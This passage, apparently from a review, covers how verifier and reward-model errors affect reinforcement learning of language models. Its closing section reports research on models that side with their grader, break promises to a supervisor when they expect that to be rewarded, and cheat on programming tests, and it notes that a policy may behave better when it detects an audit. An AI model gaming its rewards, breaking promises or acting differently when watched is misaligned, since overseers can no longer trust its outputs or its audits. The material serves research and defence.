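| Rejects correct answers in English | A longer delay, then improvement |
| Passes wrong answers that are close to the right number | Accuracy stalled |
| Passes any answer that contains a certain word | Accuracy stalled or collapsed, depending on the word |

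The systematic false negatives acted much like random noise because the models could avoid them. When the verifier rejected English, one model learned to do its calculations in Chinese. At first the verifier rejected nearly every correct answer, so its J was close to zero, yet training still worked.

The false positives did more damage. When the verifier passed near misses, its false positive rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps. Nearly every answer then earned the full reward, which left the policy little to learn from. In the experiments with words, Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with one word and 0.6% with another, compared with 85.6% with a perfect verifier.

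J does not predict the collapse. These verifiers still passed every correct answer, so their J could not fall below zero. The equations treat each answer as a separate choice, but a policy also learns general habits. Suppose it writes 75% of its answers in its usual style and gets 40% of those right. The other 25% are in a second style, and they are always wrong but always pass. The verifier passes all the correct answers and rejects 45 of every 70 wrong ones, which gives a respectable J of 0.64. But the usual style is rewarded only 40% of the time, so training favours the second style. As the second style spreads, the average reward rises from 55% towards 100% while accuracy falls from 30% towards zero.

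Something like this seems to have happened with the two words. One appeared in ordinary, mostly correct arithmetic, and the other in answers where the model made up the result. Egashira and colleagues tried many short phrases and found that the outcome could be partly predicted from how often a phrase appeared before training and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Common phrases in worse answers led to collapse, while common phrases in better answers usually led to a stall. Rare phrases in worse answers tended to die out. A developer with trusted labels for a sample of outputs could make the same two measurements for length, formatting or a confident tone.

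A verifier with a lower error rate can even produce a worse model. When the researchers made the verifier accept near misses on only one side of the right number, it passed fewer wrong answers at the start of training, but the models ended up less accurate. This was probably because the reward pushed them to guess consistently too high or too low.

Using a perfect verifier on every tenth training step was enough to turn most stalls into delays. Preventing a collapse required using it on every second step, which few developers could afford.

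### How much noise is tolerable?

Published answers to this question seem to contradict each other. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on short Python exercises. Each time an exercise came up, they decided at random, with a set probability, whether to reverse the test results for the whole group of answers to it. Without reversals, the trained model scored 0.890 out of 1 on new exercises. Its score stayed within 0.01 of that with up to 20% of groups reversed, fell by 0.02 at 30%, and fell much further at 40%. However, the true loss at 20% could be as large as 0.029.

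Reversing whole groups does relatively little harm because, when 10% of groups are reversed, the policy still gets a fully correct comparison from the other 90%. Reversing the results of 10% of individual answers gives the same J of 0.8 but changes the ranking within many groups. The best score with these individual errors was 0.864, compared with 0.900 for error-free training, though only two runs had individual errors.

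Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with AI judges, whose errors are not random. With the larger judge, the policy's best score was 0.871. With the smaller one, the policy's score peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's own scores for the policy kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of the correct results, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. The paper explicitly sets no general threshold for acceptable error.

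Earlier researchers had reported that a model could learn mathematics almost as well from answer keys that were all wrong as from correct ones. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked those keys and removed 16.4% of them, mostly because they were correct after all. When they trained the same model on the remaining wrong keys, it scored 9 points lower on a standard mathematics benchmark than with correct keys, and no better than when it was rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box.

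They found similar harm from ordinary human mistakes. In a sample of 600 tasks that ask for a database query, they corrected 372 of the reference queries. Models trained on the original sample were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected one.

The two papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest. When 10% of the mathematics keys were wrong, performance dropped by only about 1.5 points. But wrong keys affect training differently from random errors at the same overall rate. Random errors at a 10% rate give every question a J of 0.8, and they average out over many attempts. When 10% of the keys are wrong, 90% of the questions have a J of 1, but the rest reward the same wrong answer every time, so more attempts reinforce the mistake. Zhu and Kang's wrong keys were also mistakes the model itself had made, so it already tended to give the answers they rewarded. With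 50% of the keys wrong, none of the improved training algorithms they tried did clearly better than the basic one.

### Can more computing power make up for a bad verifier?

If random errors only slow learning, longer or larger training runs should make up for them. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, 2026) tested this on school mathematics with two very small models. They varied the false positive and false negative rates from 0% to 50% and had the policy answer each question 8, 16 or 32 times. More attempts helped at every noise level but did not close the gap with training on a perfect verifier. The equation they fitted to the larger model's results estimates that setting both error rates to 40% lowered accuracy by about 18 points, and that each doubling of attempts recovered only 3.4 points.

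At error rates of 30%, however, the same equation gives a loss of only 1 to 2 points. In an extra experiment, 64 attempts per question with those error rates gave better results than 4 attempts with a perfect verifier. More computing power can therefore recover some accuracy, though it would usually achieve more with a better verifier.

This doesn't refute the prediction that noise leaves the final result unchanged, because that prediction concerns unlimited training without a penalty for moving away from the starting point, and each model here went through the questions only once and with such a penalty. The paper also concludes that false negatives do more harm than false positives, but its fitted equation hardly supports this. It predicts that a verifier with 27% false negatives and no false positives would produce a policy 8 points more accurate than a perfect verifier. That is hard to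 believe, and with only one run per setting, the fit probably can't show which kind of error is worse.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

Zhang, whose audit of faulty Python tests was described earlier, also ran a training experiment on natural errors. Zhang trained some policies on the original tests and others on the extra ones, kept everything else the same, and specified the main analyses in advance. After 400 steps, the policies trained on the original tests earned 8.4 points more reward but were only 0.2 points worse on new exercises (90% interval −0.4 to 0.7).

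These errors were systematic, since a wrong program that passed once would always pass. But their share of the rewarded programs rose only from 14.5% early in training to 15.2% at the end. One reason may be that the wrong programs had little in common that a policy could learn. On the exercise that produced the most persistent errors, the 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were all different. A correct program also earns the same reward as a wrong one that passes, so where the policy produces both, the reward gives the wrong one no advantage.

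The reassurance is limited, because training with either set of tests improved accuracy on new exercises of the same kind by less than 3 points. With gains that small, even a harmful set could hardly have produced a large difference in accuracy between the policies. Larger models and longer training could give a different result.

A check that took little compute predicted, before training, where the errors would be. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs for each exercise and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Exercises with more such programs tended to have more false positives during training (a rank correlation of 0.80). A developer could use this check to choose which tests to repair first.

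### What the kind of error explains

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the kind of error matters more than the error rate, which fits the experiments above. Random errors mostly delay learning. A wrong answer key does lasting harm, but mainly to the policy's performance on that question. The worst errors reward a behavior that the policy can use on every question.

Some results still don't fit:

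- Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which one model learned well with 40% random errors, while another collapsed at 30%, although its J was still 0.4.
- Random rewards have a J of zero, so they should teach nothing. Yet in one experiment they raised a Qwen model's mathematics score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The model may have already seen the benchmark, or training may have strengthened habits it already had. Other families of models gained little or got worse.
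- In the Python experiments by Rad and colleagues, false positives did somewhat more harm than false negatives at the same J, which is the opposite of what Mitsuhashi and colleagues concluded.

Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so it is hard to tell which findings hold for language models in general.

### Accuracy that goes out of date

A verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of outputs applies to the policy that wrote them. Training changes the policy's outputs. The policy may learn a habit the verifier wrongly rewards, and its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that worked without reference answers and rejected 68% of the wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. At 17% specificity, a verifier must accept more than 83% of correct answers to keep J above zero. That comparison used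 different models, not one model in training, and there is still little direct evidence on how quickly a verifier's accuracy changes during training.

The remedy is to repeat the random audit from the previous section at regular intervals, each time on the policy's current outputs. Two audits of 200 outputs might look like this:

| | Before training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs passed | 90 of 100 | 114 of 120 |
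| Wrong outputs passed | 10 of 100 | 60 of 80 |
| Average reward | 50% | 87% |
| True accuracy | 50% | 60% |
| J | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The reward rose by 37 points, but accuracy rose by only 10. The developer should then read the 60 wrong outputs that the verifier passed and look for a shared feature, such as length or a stock phrase. If there is one, the developer can repair the verifier and resume training from an earlier version of the policy.

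The checks have to start early. In the arithmetic experiment, the verifier that accepted near misses was almost useless after 50 steps, and the policy trained with the smaller AI judge was at its best by step 39. A check at the end would have found the problem too late to prevent it. Later checks also need larger samples, because a policy that is right 95% of the time produces only about 10 wrong outputs in 200.

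### From verifiers to reward models

Most of these experiments used verifiers that mark answers right or wrong. Systematic errors probably matter more with a learned reward model.

One difference is that fitting a reward model averages out many random errors before they affect the policy. If raters mislabel 20% of pairs at random, the Bradley-Terry formula still scores the better response about 1.4 points higher, which corresponds to an 80% chance of being preferred. With enough labels, the reward model ranks the responses correctly, but the gaps between their scores are smaller than they would be without the errors. A preference for confident wrong answers that raters share does not average out, and the reward model will apply it to every new response.

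Scores from a reward model also usually have no fixed maximum. In the arithmetic experiment, by contrast, learning stalled once nearly every answer had earned the full reward of 1. If a reward model gives longer answers higher scores, the policy may always be able to raise its score by writing a still longer answer, so it could keep getting worse instead of stalling.

Some direct evidence also comes from a 2023 study of learned reward models by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, cited by Mitsuhashi and colleagues. It found that the distance a policy has moved from its starting point predicts the gap between its score and its true quality. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in the rewards from AI judges. Policies learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps.

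Still, treating a reward model's errors as random can help. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates how often a reward model gives the wrong verdict and corrects the training signal accordingly. The correction improved accuracy by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming. But a similar correction did not help when Zhu and Kang tried it on their wrong answer keys, even though they supplied the true error rate.

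### When the grader becomes the target

In all these cases, the policy has to produce a rewarded error by chance before training can reinforce it. A model that has some information about how developers train it could instead infer what its *grader*, meaning whatever scores its outputs, is likely to reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards good work, a model that aims for reward behaves the same way as one that aims to do the task well.

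The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore taught models different things about the grader. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented articles and papers. In one set, the grader preferred one way of writing a loop in Python, while users or OpenAI's leadership preferred another. The other set reversed the preferences. If each copy then writes loops the way its supposed grader prefers, the grader's preference influences the model more than the other party's. The researchers measured how much more often the first copy used a given style than the second did.

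They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more, on average, across 14 coding tests. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the difference changed comparatively little, so the models had not just become more responsive to any stated preference.

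Another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Share of cases in which the model broke its promise | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Believed the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise at a rate close to the 87% before it had read any of the documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. It mostly kept its promise once it believed that honesty would be rewarded.

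The researchers tested the method on models with known tendencies. One was a version of gpt-oss-120b that outside researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests for a higher reward. It shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. A second model trained to cheat shifted far less, though a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), notes that its cheating habit was also weaker.

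The o3 results come from one training run, and the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. Safety training might also have reduced the trend. But if reward-seeking grows with reinforcement learning, it weakens the repeated checks described above. A policy that can detect an audit may behave better during it than at other times, so the audited outputs should come from ordinary use, with no sign to the model that they will be graded.
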